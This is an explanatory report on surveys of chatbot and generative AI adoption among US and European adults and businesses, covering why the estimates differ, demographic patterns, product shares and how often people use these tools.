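# Who uses large language models: ordinary people and small businesses, what they use them for, and how often

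## What counts as using a language model, and why do surveys disagree about how many do?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in answer to a request. Its developers first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous collection of writing. They then train it to follow instructions and keep up a conversation. It builds an answer one piece at a time, basing each new piece on the request and everything it has written so far. Since so much ordinary work consists of reading and writing, the same program can draft a letter to a landlord, explain a tax form or turn scribbled notes into a quote for a customer.

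Most people who use a language model do so through a chatbot, a product that answers what a person types or says in a conversation. The best known is ChatGPT, which the US company OpenAI launched in late 2022. Others include Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. Many surveys ask instead about generative AI, a wider term for AI that creates text, images, audio or video on request, so someone who only makes pictures with the image generator Midjourney counts as a user. The term "artificial intelligence" is wider still and includes robots, voice recognition and the statistical software that banks have long used to screen payments for fraud.

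Embedded AI is built into another product, such as a search engine that puts a summary above its results or an accounting program that suggests a category for each expense. People may use it without noticing. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using other software. A shop owner might tell one to record a month's receipts, and it would open the mailbox, read the attachments and enter the amounts in the books.

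The adoption rate is the share of people or firms that say they used the technology at all during a stated period. It counts a person who asked ChatGPT for a recipe once the same as a person who keeps it open all day. Researchers measure the intensity of use in days, hours, messages or tasks. Sources also define "small business" differently, with cut-offs that may be 20, 50, 250 or 500 employees.

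### How researchers measure use

In a household survey, researchers question a sample of the public. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 US adults that the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, conducted between 17 and 23 February 2026. A survey like this reaches retired people, students and the unemployed, and covers free tools and private use that no employer or bank would know about. It depends on people understanding the questions and remembering what they did. Its estimates are also less precise for small groups. Pew's margin of error is 1.6 percentage points for all adults but 4.3 points for the 723 respondents under 30, and a sample of that size will contain only a handful of roofers or bookkeepers. Pew's response rate was 3%, counting refusals at every stage from recruitment onward. Pew weights its answers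 so that the sample matches the population on age, education, frequency of internet use and other traits, but this corrects for refusals only as far as those traits account for people's willingness to answer.

An employee survey has the same strengths and weaknesses, but it covers only people with jobs and asks about their work. Employees can report tasks that their managers don't know about, but they are unreliable sources on what happens elsewhere in the company.

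A firm survey has one respondent answer for a whole business. The largest in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which publishes new results every two weeks. It covers about 1.2 million businesses, split into six panels, and each panel gets the questionnaire once every 12 weeks for a year, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, by the Census economists Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026). Around 117,000 businesses answered over the winter of 2025–26, a response rate of about 10%. That is enough to break results down by state, industry and business size. But the survey leaves out farms and businesses without employees, so a freelance bookkeeper or a plumber who works alone is not included.

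Some AI companies publish studies of their chat records, in which software sorts a sample of conversations into topics or tasks, usually without a person reading them. These studies don't rely on people remembering what they did. But the records contain no non-users, so they can't be used to calculate an adoption rate, and each company has only its own customers' chats. Someone who uses ChatGPT at home and Copilot at work appears as two people. The software also has to classify requests whose purpose is unclear, such as one for a spreadsheet formula that could be for a job or a child's homework. This is likely one reason why chat records and surveys differ on the tasks people do at work.

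Payment data show what businesses buy. Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards and spending software, publishes a monthly index of AI adoption based on its customers' transactions. A business counts as an adopter in any month in which Ramp observes a payment for an AI product or service, according to *AI adoption in 2026* by the investor Nathan Benaich (2026). The index covers more than 85,000 businesses and stood at 55.9% in September 2026. It omits employees' use of free tools, AI features inside other software, and how heavily a firm uses what it has bought, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

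The blog describes the result as covering "all businesses", but the sample consists only of Ramp's customers. In the Census survey for 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% of US firms reported using AI, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Ramp's figure is more than twice as high, even though payment data miss free use and so would be expected to come out lower than a survey. Either Ramp's customers differ from US businesses in general, or owners under-report AI use in the Census survey, or quite possibly both.

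Some researchers also publish exposure scores, which estimate how much of a job or task AI could help with. A high score for accountants reflects the kind of work they do and isn't evidence that any of them has used a chatbot.

### Three surveys from the same two months

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve Board, compares three US surveys from the end of 2025. The first is the Census survey. The second is the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of adults aged 18 to 64 that gets between 5,000 and 6,000 responses to its questions on generative AI. The third is the Survey of Business Uncertainty, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of business executives, which got 1,032 responses to its questions on AI in November 2025.

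| Survey | Date | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | December 2025 | Share of firms that use AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | Share of workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | Share of the labour force at firms that use AI | 78% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | Share of the labour force at firms that use language models | 54% |

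The highest figure is 60 percentage points above the lowest. Earlier estimates also varied widely. Allen cites a review by Crane, Green and Soto of 16 surveys, in which estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to 40%.

Surveys disagree partly because they count different units. If one marketing employee at a company of 500 uses ChatGPT, a count of firms includes one adopter, while a count of employees at adopting firms includes all 500 people. A household survey that reached all 500 would count one user and 499 non-users. All three counts are correct, which is why Allen treats the executives' figure as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI at work. He does not consider the gap between 41% of workers and 54% of the labour force very wide.

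The 41% has some support from a Pew survey that used a different sample and asked only about chatbots. Pew found in February 2026 that 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work. Surveys of individuals seem to agree with each other fairly well, and the disagreement is mostly among surveys of firms.

### What weighting does

Allen thinks survey results vary mostly because surveys cover different mixes of firms and weight them differently. A firm-weighted rate counts every firm equally, while an employment-weighted rate counts each firm in proportion to its number of employees. In the US, the two rates diverge because about 57% of firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% of firms with 250 or more account for 56.2% of employment.

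The effect can be calculated from published adoption rates. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the rates from the six most recent Census surveys up to early October 2026 for each of seven firm sizes. The table below merges the four smallest sizes into one class using their simple average, as Allen does, and adds Allen's figures for each class's share of firms and jobs.

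| Employees | Firms using AI | Share of all firms | Share of all employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 22.6% | 95% | 26.6% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% | 1.5% | 9.7% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% | 0.9% | 56.2% |

The firm-weighted rate multiplies each adoption rate by the share of firms and adds up the results:

(0.95 × 22.6) + (0.026 × 27.9) + (0.015 × 33.5) + (0.009 × 40.7) ≈ 23%

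The employment-weighted rate uses the same answers with the last column instead:

(0.266 × 22.6) + (0.076 × 27.9) + (0.097 × 33.5) + (0.562 × 40.7) ≈ 34%

No firm has changed its answer, but the largest firms contribute less than half a point to the first total and almost 23 points to the second.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by Census economists, does the same calculation with the full data. It reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. That period overlaps with Allen's three surveys, so we can check his explanation directly. The executives' survey found 78%, which is 60 points above the unweighted Census figure. Weighting accounts for 14 of those points, and the other 46 must have another cause.

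The reverse check gives much the same answer. The Atlanta survey includes many big companies, with 27.4% of its respondents coming from firms with 250 or more employees, against 2.2% in the Census survey. When the Atlanta researchers count each firm once, 69.4% use AI, but applying the Census adoption rates from the table to Atlanta's mix of firm sizes gives only about 30%. Executives in the Atlanta survey report far more AI use than Census respondents at firms of similar size, and reweighting can't remove that difference. The mechanism Allen describes is real, but it doesn't explain most of the gap between the two firm surveys.

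### What the question asks

The Atlanta Fed gives executives a list of seven kinds of technology: robotics, self-driving vehicles, machine learning on data, machine learning on images, language models that write text, tools that make pictures or video, and "other". A firm that uses any of them counts as using AI. The Census Bureau asks a yes-or-no question about whether the business used "Artificial Intelligence" in the last two weeks, with a few examples in brackets. A list reminds people of technology they might otherwise leave out. The manager of a plant with a robotic arm might tick "robotics" on the Atlanta Fed's list but answer no to the Census Bureau's question. The 78% also includes firms, employing 24% of the labour force, that use some kind of AI but, according to their executives, no language model.

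The clearest evidence on wording comes from a question the Census Bureau changed. Until the autumn of 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the Bureau meant this wording to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy research organisation, says it also left out producing marketing materials, organising accounting or tax information, and brainstorming ideas for new products. These are the kinds of things a small firm would do with a chatbot. Ramp publishes a rival index, so it had a commercial interest in criticising the question, but its criticism was reasonable. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* called the phrase "confusing econ-speak" and pointed out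 that a software company would hardly know how to answer it. Ramp's own figure for business AI adoption at the time was 46.6%.

In November 2025 the Bureau replaced the phrase with "in any of its business functions". Goldschlag reports that the national rate was 10% in September under the old wording and 17.3% in the first survey under the new one. Nearly all of that jump must come from the change in wording, because Allen puts growth under the old wording at 3.9 points over the previous year, or less than one point every two months. The size of the jump varied by sector. In professional services, which includes lawyers and accountants, the rate rose by 10.6 points, or 47%. In manufacturing it rose by only 7.5 points, but that was an increase of 159%, from a little under 5% to about 12%. A factory whose office staff write emails with ChatGPT would correctly answer no to the old question,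 because it isn't using AI to produce goods, but yes to the new one.

Anyone who joins the two series into one line will therefore see a boom at the end of 2025 that did not happen. A reader who knows only the old series may still believe that about one in ten American firms uses AI, although the rate under the current definition had reached 24.6% by early October 2026.

According to Willison, the wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when the Census question began referring to "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. The new name results from a presidential executive order on terminology. The examples in the question also changed, from general techniques such as machine learning to specific uses such as marketing, coding and customer service. According to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*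 (2026), 13.9% of firms now say they do not know whether they use AI, up from 10 or 11% in late 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase, and for some months it will be hard to separate confusion about the name from real changes in use.

Pew changed its question too. In August 2024 it asked people who had heard at least a little about chatbots, "Have you ever used an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?" It counted everyone else as a non-user, and found that 33% of adults had used one. In February 2026 it asked all adults, "Do you ever use" such a chatbot, and 49% said yes. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up could truthfully say yes to the old question and no to the new one, which would lower the later figure. Asking everyone would raise it slightly, because a few people who say they have heard nothing about chatbots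 may have used one. The first effect is probably larger, since people often try a new product and drop it. If so, chatbot use grew by at least the 16 points between the two figures.

### How much use is enough, and who is answering

Respondents also have to decide how much use counts. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers use generative AI for their job, 35% had used it at least once in the previous week, and 12% had used it every day. A shop manager whose assistant once asked Gemini to reword a sign could reasonably answer yes or no. Allen suggests that Census respondents may still take the question to mean substantial use, because for two years the Bureau asked about using AI to produce goods and services, and many firms answer the survey several times.

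In the supplement to the Census survey, 18% of firms said they used AI in a business function, while 23% said their workers used AI in their tasks (41% when firms are weighted by employment). Some firms evidently know that their employees use chatbots but don't count this as the company using AI.

Surveys can also appear to disagree because their percentages are shares of different groups. Allen cites a survey by Hartley and colleagues in which 33% of workers who use generative AI use it daily. The Real-Time Population Survey's figure is 12%, but that is a share of all workers. In that survey, 41% of workers use generative AI, so daily users make up 29% of users (12 divided by 41), which removes most of the disagreement.

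Survey results also depend on what the respondent knows about the firm's AI use. If every firm that answered "do not know" in the Census survey in late 2025 had been using AI, the rate would have risen from 18% to about 29%, which is the most that these answers could add. Respondents who wrongly answer no are a bigger problem, because their errors can't be detected in the data. Surveys from 2023 and 2024 found a fair amount of shadow AI, meaning employees' use of AI without management's knowledge or approval. Allen doubts that it still affects the estimates much, given how much AI use executives now report.

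Surveys of firms may miss some use, because respondents at many firms seem not to know what their colleagues are doing. If 41% of workers use generative AI and firms with 54% of the labour force use language models, then either about three in four workers at those firms are users, which seems high, or a good deal of use goes on at firms whose executives did not report any. In the Census supplement, firms where at least some workers use AI account for 41% of employment. That figure should be well above the share of individual workers who use it, but the two are equal. This evidence is only suggestive, since the populations differ a little and generative AI includes more than text.

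Some people may instead overstate their use of AI to look up to date. When ChatGPT was new, companies worried about leaks of confidential data, and both managers and employees had a motive to keep quiet about using it. Allen thinks senior leaders now face the opposite pressure, since they may feel they should be able to point to AI as an efficiency measure. Executives are also more convinced of AI's effects than their staff. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, who expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. This difference doesn't prove that anyone exaggerates current use, and Allen says only that the question needs more research. No one has measured the effect, which could be large or close to nothing.

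Allen recommends a different survey for each question, which seems right: the Census survey for the share of businesses that have adopted AI, the Real-Time Population Survey for the share of workers who use generative AI on the job, and the executives' survey for the upper limit of access at work. A reader can learn very little from a headline such as "78% use AI" without knowing whether the 78% are firms, workers, or workers at firms. The same caution applies to the consultancy McKinsey's 2026 survey, cited by Benaich, in which nearly nine in ten respondents say their organisations regularly use AI. More than a third of the respondents work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

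### Search summaries and other use that people may not count

All these surveys assume that people know when they are using AI. Pew's researchers did not take this for granted when they asked about household devices. They first asked who had a thermostat, then explained that some thermostats use AI to learn a household's heating pattern, and only then asked whether the respondent had one of those. Even after the explanation, 4% of people with a thermostat were not sure. (A thermostat of this kind need not contain a language model, which is a reason to be careful with any figure for "AI in the home".)

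Search engines are a harder case, because Google and others now often place a summary written by a language model above the ordinary links, and many people read it. When Gottfried and colleagues asked US adults whether they ever read these summaries, 60% said yes, 30% said no and 10% were not sure. Since 49% use a chatbot, at least 11% of adults must read AI summaries without using one, and the true number is higher if some chatbot users skip the summaries. Counting these readers raises the share of American adults who use language models from about half to at least 60%.

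There is a decent argument for counting people who read the AI answers above search results as users. They read text that a language model wrote, and may have acted on it in choosing a medicine or a contractor. Someone who typed the same question into ChatGPT and got much the same paragraph would clearly count. The argument against is that people using a search engine never asked for a language model's answer. They searched as they had for twenty years, and the search company decided to put the answer on top. If reading it is enough to make someone a user, then so is reading a product description that a shop produced with a chatbot, and the category would soon include nearly everyone with an internet connection.

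People seem to take the second view themselves. When Pew asked respondents for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots and science fiction, and 3% named search engines. Someone who thinks of AI as chatbots could easily read an AI-generated summary and, an hour later, answer no to a general question about whether they use AI. Similarly, a business owner may not know that their accounting program has started sorting expenses with a language model after an update. Ramp's index would not show this use either, because the owner is still paying for accounting software.

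Unless a survey asks about summaries or built-in features by name, its figures are closest to a count of people who deliberately used a chatbot or similar tool.

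## Who uses chatbots?

About half of American adults use a chatbot. Gottfried and colleagues at Pew put the share at 49% in February 2026, up from 33% in August 2024. The share is higher in the Real-Time Population Survey, in which 61.8% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for work, for themselves or both in the second quarter of 2026 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*).

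Nearly all of this 13-point gap disappears when the two surveys cover the same ages and months. Pew includes people aged 65 and over, who are a little under a quarter of American adults, and only 23% of them use chatbots. Without them, Pew's figure would be about 57%:

(49 − 0.23 × 23) ÷ 0.77 ≈ 57

Pew also did its interviews a quarter earlier. In the first quarter of 2026, the Real-Time Population Survey's figure was 57.9%, about a point above the adjusted Pew figure. Wording may account for the remaining difference, since the Real-Time Population Survey gives employed people two chances to say yes, with one question about their job and one about life outside it. But the difference is also within sampling error, so it may be due to chance.

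The quarterly series gives the best view of the trend:

| Quarter | Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 44.6% |
| Q4 2024 | 46.3% |
| Q1 2025 | 48.0% |
| Q2 2025 | 51.9% |
| Q3 2025 | 54.5% |
| Q4 2025 | 55.9% |
| Q1 2026 | 57.9% |
| Q2 2026 | 61.8% |

The average rise is about 2.5 points a quarter. The two largest rises, 3.9 points each, both came in second quarters, and the series is not seasonally adjusted, so the jump in spring 2026 is weak evidence that adoption is speeding up.

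Use of generative AI has grown both at work and outside it. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Equitable Growth, 2026), a summary by the survey's researchers, reports that the share of workers who use it for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that use outside work reached 54.8% of all adults aged 18 to 64, up from 45.9% a year earlier.

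Other polls from the same months give a wider range. YouGov (2026) found in mid-February that 63% of Americans had used AI, though only 23% used it regularly. The 63% is 14 points above Pew's result from about a week later, but it covers AI of any kind and includes people who tried it once and stopped. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026), based on a March poll with the research group Epoch AI, puts use in the past week at 50%. In May, SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) found that 65% of adults had used an AI platform in the past week. Ipsos and SSRS both cover all adults and ask about one week, and two months of growth would explain two or three points at most, so the 15-point gap must come mostly from differences in their samples and questions.

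Even the Ipsos figure is hard to reconcile with Pew's. In Pew's survey, 34% of adults use a chatbot at least several times a week and another 15% use one less often, so the share in any week must be between 34% and 49%. Ipsos shows people a list of named services and asks which they have used. This may count people who have used Gemini or Meta AI inside another product and don't think of themselves as chatbot users.

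### The Census Bureau's household figures

The Census Bureau also asks the public about AI in its Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey. It sampled about 30,000 households in June 2025, and 57% of adults said that someone in their household had used an AI tool in the past two months (U.S. Census Bureau, *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey*, April 2026).

USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI*, an article from a non-profit that republishes government data, opens by reporting that 57% of Americans have used AI tools and only later explains that the question was about households. A grandmother who has never opened ChatGPT counts towards the 57% if her grandson lives with her and does his homework with it. The figure is therefore not the share of adults who use AI, although people often quote it that way. It also includes some AI embedded in other products,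 since about a fifth of respondents ticked AI "integrated into another product you use" as one of the listed uses. In the same quarter, 51.9% of working-age adults used generative AI themselves.

The survey's newer figure covers only workers. In March 2026, about 55% of them said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). The Real-Time Population Survey found 45% two months later. The Census definition is broader, with machine learning and voice recognition among its examples, and a list of 11 tasks gives people more to recognise. The surveys agree much better on recent use. 30% of the Bureau's AI users had not used it in the previous week, which leaves about 39% of workers who had. In the Real-Time Population Survey of November 2025, 35% of workers had used generative AI in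 the previous week.

### Age

Chatbot use among Americans varies more by age than by any other trait in Pew's results. Pew found that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those 65 and over. The gap between the two youngest groups is about as large as its sampling error. Adults aged 30 to 49 have caught up with those under 30 since 2024 and are at least as likely to use chatbots every day. Daily users make up 34% of the 30 to 49 group, 31% of those under 30 and 7% of those 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026).

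Many older people don't use chatbots because they have never heard of them. Three in ten Americans aged 65 and over, or around four in ten of the non-users in that age group, told Pew they had heard nothing at all about chatbots. One in twenty adults under 30 said the same.

Use falls less steeply with age in the Census household data. In *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, written for the Phoenix Center, a policy research group in Washington, Ford and Ford (2026) analysed 7,209 responses to the June 2025 survey. Household use ranged from 68.6% among adults aged 18 to 29 down to 37.4% among those 70 and over. It was lower for people in their thirties (60.2%) than for people in their forties (65.1%), although Ford and Ford describe a steady decline with age. This is probably because parents in their forties often have a teenager at home. About 12% of all respondents reported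 that someone in the household had used AI for schoolwork.

Ford and Ford also estimate how much each trait matters when the others are held constant. AI use is 8 points higher among people under 30 than among people in their thirties, but the gap is 15 points among people with the same education, income and other traits. Young adults use AI more even though they earn less and fewer of them have finished a degree.

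### Income and education

Pew sorts people into three income tiers, adjusting for household size and local prices. For a household of three, the lower tier ends at about $51,900 a year and the upper tier begins at about $155,600. In the lower tier, 41% of people use chatbots, compared with 49% in the middle tier and 66% in the upper. The main divide is between the well-off and everyone else, since the 17-point gap between the middle and upper tiers is about twice the 8-point gap between the lower and middle tiers.

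The Census figures, which use unadjusted income, rise from 40.2% of adults in households with incomes below $25,000 to 76.7% in those with incomes of $150,000 or more. Since this is a measure of households, part of the gap may arise simply because high-income households often have two earners, and two people have more chances to use AI than one.

Pew did not publish its 2026 results by education, so the figures here come from Census data. USAFacts reports that 29.6% of respondents who had not finished high school lived in a household where someone had used AI, compared with 46.1% of those with a high school diploma, 55.8% of those with some college or a two-year degree, and 74.9% of those with a bachelor's degree. Ford and Ford count people with a graduate or professional degree separately and find 79.7% among them.

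Educated people also tend to earn more and to work at desks, so these gaps overlap. In Ford and Ford's data, households of people with a bachelor's degree are 29 percentage points more likely to use AI than those of people who never went to college. The gap shrinks to 15 points after controlling for people's income, age, race, sex, remote work and whether they live in a metropolitan area, so these factors account for about half of it.

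Income and education both predict whether a household uses AI at all. Among households that do, education also predicts how many kinds of use they report, but income has little bearing on this. If subscription costs were holding poorer users back, one might expect them to do fewer things with AI, and they don't seem to. This is evidence against price as the main reason for the income gap, but it isn't decisive, because the survey counts kinds of use and not hours, and because Ford and Ford could not control for occupation. An accountant and a warehouse worker differ in how much of their day a chatbot could help with, as well as in income.

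### Race and ethnicity

Asian Americans use chatbots more than other groups in every survey that reports them separately. Pew found that 70% use chatbots, compared with 49% of Black adults, 49% of Hispanic adults and 46% of White adults. Roughly half of Asian adults use one daily. Pew's sample of 554 Asian adults represents only English speakers and has a margin of error of 5.6 points, but the lead is far larger than that. The lead remains when Gottfried and colleagues account for age, sex, income and education. The differences among the other three groups are within the margin of error.

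In the Census household data, Asian respondents are again well ahead, at 78%, compared with 57% for White respondents. Two analyses of the survey disagree about Black and Hispanic respondents. USAFacts gives 46.6% for Black and 50.3% for Hispanic respondents, while Ford and Ford give 52.2% and 45.2%. Ford and Ford probably swapped the two labels. Their table lists Black people as 14.2% of adults and Hispanic people as 11.7%, although Hispanic adults outnumber Black adults in the United States. Exchanging the labels makes the population shares roughly right and brings the usage rates close to those from USAFacts.

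Black and Hispanic respondents were behind White respondents in a June 2025 survey and level with them in Pew's survey eight months later. These results can't show whether the gap closed, because one survey was about households' use of AI tools and the other was about individuals' use of chatbots.

Pew found that Republicans and Democrats are about equally likely to use chatbots, at 49% and 50%. Each figure includes independents who lean towards that party.

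### Work and study

People with jobs use AI more than people without. In the Census data, 66.7% of employed respondents reported household use, compared with 44.1% of those USAFacts calls unemployed. That second group is probably everyone without a job, including retired people. If so, the age gap explains much of the difference.

Among people who work from home at least one day a week, 79.7% reported household use, compared with 51.5% of everyone else. The second group includes people without jobs, so the comparison overstates the difference between remote workers and other workers. Household use differed much less by location, at 59.5% in metropolitan areas and 54.5% outside them.

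Chatbot use is probably most common among students, though American surveys seldom report them separately. Euronews (2026), citing official EU figures, reports that students are the top users of AI tools in all 25 EU countries that have data.

### Men and women

In 2024 American men were more likely than women to use chatbots, by 39% to 28%. By February 2026 the figures were 50% and 47%, a difference within the margin of error, according to Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026). Pew's change of wording may have contributed a little to this narrowing, if more men than women had tried a chatbot and given up by 2024, but it is unlikely to explain the full 8 points.

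OpenAI's records for ChatGPT suggest that the change was real. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues (2025) classified users' first names as typically masculine or typically feminine. About 80% of active users had masculine names soon after the launch, but by mid-2025 slightly more than half had feminine ones. The method can't classify every name and the data cover the whole world, so this is a check on Pew's result rather than a second measurement of the same thing.

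It also covers only ChatGPT, and data from ChatGPT's accounts alone would suggest that the gender gap is gone. Pew found that 44% of both men and women use ChatGPT, but that men are more likely to use most other chatbots. Gemini is used by 29% of men and 20% of women, Copilot by 22% and 13%, Grok by 11% and 4%, and Claude by 9% and 4%. It seems that women have taken up the best-known product as readily as men, but that men try more products.

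Men also use chatbots more often than women. In Pew's survey, 27% of men and 20% of women use them daily. The U.S. Census Bureau found a wider gap in March 2026 among workers who use AI on the job. In the previous week, 30% of the men and 17% of the women had used it every day, although equal shares had not used it at all.

The Census household survey of June 2025 is an outlier, with 61.7% of men and 52.4% of women reporting that someone in their household had used AI. The 9-point gap is strange because a husband and wife who both answer correctly give the same answer. If all the answers were correct, the gap could only come from people who live without a partner of the other sex. It seems more likely that some women didn't know about, or didn't report, other household members' AI use. Men may also be quicker to call something AI. Ford and Ford find the gap mainly among people with less education,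 which fits either explanation.

### Which products people use

Nearly nine in ten chatbot users use ChatGPT, far more than use any rival. The share of American adults who use it rose from 18% in July 2023 to 23% in early 2024, 34% in early 2025 and 44% in February 2026. The first three figures are for people who had ever used it, so the recent growth is, if anything, steeper than it looks.

The table shows the shares from Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) alongside weekly use from Ipsos's questionnaire results (2026). The last column comes from Epoch AI, which pooled three rounds of the Ipsos poll from March and April 2026 to compare the incomes of each product's weekly users.

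| Product | Adults who ever use it (Pew) | Adults who used it in the past week (Ipsos) | Weekly users with household income of $100,000 or more (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 31% | 60.3% |
| Gemini | 24% | 21% | 55.9% |
| Copilot | 17% | 11% | 63.7% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 8% | 36.5% |
| Grok | 8% | 5% | 56.2% |
| Claude | 6% | 3% | 79.8% |

The Pew column adds up to well over 49% because chatbot users use a little more than two products on average. ChatGPT has many occasional users, while Gemini's weekly figure is nearly as high as its figure for any use. Gemini users may have made it a habit, or they may just come across it every week because it now appears on so many Android phones and Google pages. The two columns come from different surveys, so small differences in the ratios mean little.

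Half of American adults live in households with incomes of $100,000 or more. Most of the chatbots draw more than half of their users from this group, as expected given the income gap in overall use. The exception is Meta AI, which Meta has put inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, apps that people of all incomes already had. Almost a third of its weekly users have household incomes under $50,000, compared with 24% of adults. Four in five Claude users have household incomes of $100,000 or more. Epoch AI's sample included only 201 Claude users, but even the low end of its 90% confidence interval is 75%. A study based on Claude's chat records therefore describes people with unusually high household incomes.

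To catch careless answers, the poll also listed a service that doesn't exist, "Clarity AI". Epoch AI removed the 43 people who claimed to use it, just under 1% of the about 5,070 respondents across the three rounds. Careless answers therefore barely affect the figures for ChatGPT, but they matter for small products. Ipsos reports that 1% of adults used DeepSeek in the past week and 1% used Character.AI, roughly the same share as claimed to use the fake service.

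### Other countries

The best international figures on individuals come from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Its *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that 33% of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU had used generative AI in the three months before they were surveyed in 2025. Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026) notes that national statistical offices surveyed around 330,000 people. Eurostat first asked about generative AI in 2025, so there is no trend yet, and the next results are due in April 2027.

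Most of Eurostat's interviews took place in the second quarter of 2025, when 51.9% of working-age Americans used generative AI. Europe was behind, but probably by less than the measured gap of 19 points. Eurostat includes people up to age 74, and few older people use generative AI. It also asks about using tools "to create content" such as text, images, code or videos, so someone who had only asked ChatGPT which bus to take might well answer no.

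Europe has the same divides as the United States, but the age gap is wider. In the EU, 64% of people aged 16 to 24 had used generative AI, compared with only 7% of those aged 65 to 74. Men were slightly more likely than women to have used it (35% to 30%). The rate was 49% among people with a high level of education, 26% among those with a medium level and 22% among those with a low level. The small gap between the last two is misleading because teenagers still at school count as having a low level of education and use AI a great deal. Euronews reports that in Ireland the group with the least education uses AI the most.

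People in the highest-income households are the main users in 22 EU countries. In Belgium and Slovakia, the main users are people in the lowest-income households, perhaps again because of students living on their own.

Differences between countries are large:

| Country | People aged 16–74 who used generative AI, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Norway | 56% |
| Denmark | 48% |
| Estonia, Malta, Switzerland | 47% |
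| Finland | 46% |
| EU average | 33% |
| Bulgaria | 23% |
| Italy | 20% |
| Romania | 18% |

Income explains only part of the differences between European countries. The rich Nordic countries are near the top, and Romania and Bulgaria, two of the EU's poorer members, are near the bottom. But Italy is a good deal richer than Estonia and has less than half its rate of use. Estonia and Romania have almost the same income per head after adjusting for prices, but Estonia's rate is two and a half times Romania's. Eurostat links use to general digital skills, which fits Estonia, since it moved most of its public services online long before chatbots appeared.

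Europe's workers may have caught up with America's since then. The European Central Bank surveys about 20,000 people in 11 countries every month, and its economists found that the share of workers using AI doubled from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office* (2026). That is above the 45% of American workers who used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026 and just below the 55% in the Census Bureau's broader count. Which American figure is the fairer comparison depends on how the European respondents understood the word "AI".

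Few household surveys exist outside rich countries, so researchers rely on web traffic or account data. Liu and Wang, whose work Ford and Ford review, used traffic to the 40 largest generative AI tools in more than 200 economies. In early 2024, low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of ChatGPT traffic, although they have around a twelfth of the world's people. Traffic data count visits rather than visitors, so one person who opens ChatGPT thirty times a day counts as much as thirty people who open it once. They also miss use through phone apps, which may be how many people in poorer countries get online. Both problems would make the gap in users smaller than the gap in traffic, but would hardly eliminate it.

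Account data suggest that countries in the middle of the world's income range have been catching up. Chatterji and colleagues report that ChatGPT use grew especially fast between May 2024 and May 2025 in countries with a GDP per head of roughly $10,000 to $40,000, such as Brazil. Many of these countries started from a low base, which makes fast growth easier. The poorest countries, those in Liu and Wang's 1%, fall below that range.

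## How often do people use them, and for how long?

About half of the Americans who use chatbots use them every day. Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that roughly a quarter of adults used chatbots daily: 4% almost constantly, 12% several times a day, and the rest about once a day. Daily use was more common among men and people under 50. Another quarter of adults used chatbots several times a week or less, and half never did.

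Nearly four in ten adults told Pew they interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 16% use a chatbot that often. The rest of the four in ten were presumably thinking of search summaries, smart speakers and other embedded AI.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) gives a much lower estimate of daily use. It reports that nearly 90% of people who use generative AI use it every week, but only a quarter use it every day. The Lab's adoption rate for May 2026 is the same as the Real-Time Population Survey's, so its frequency figures probably come from that survey too. The survey's researchers ask about the previous week, so someone who skipped Sunday would not count as a daily user. Pew asks how often people use chatbots in general, and the same person could reasonably answer "about once a day". Both sources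 suggest that most users use AI at least weekly.

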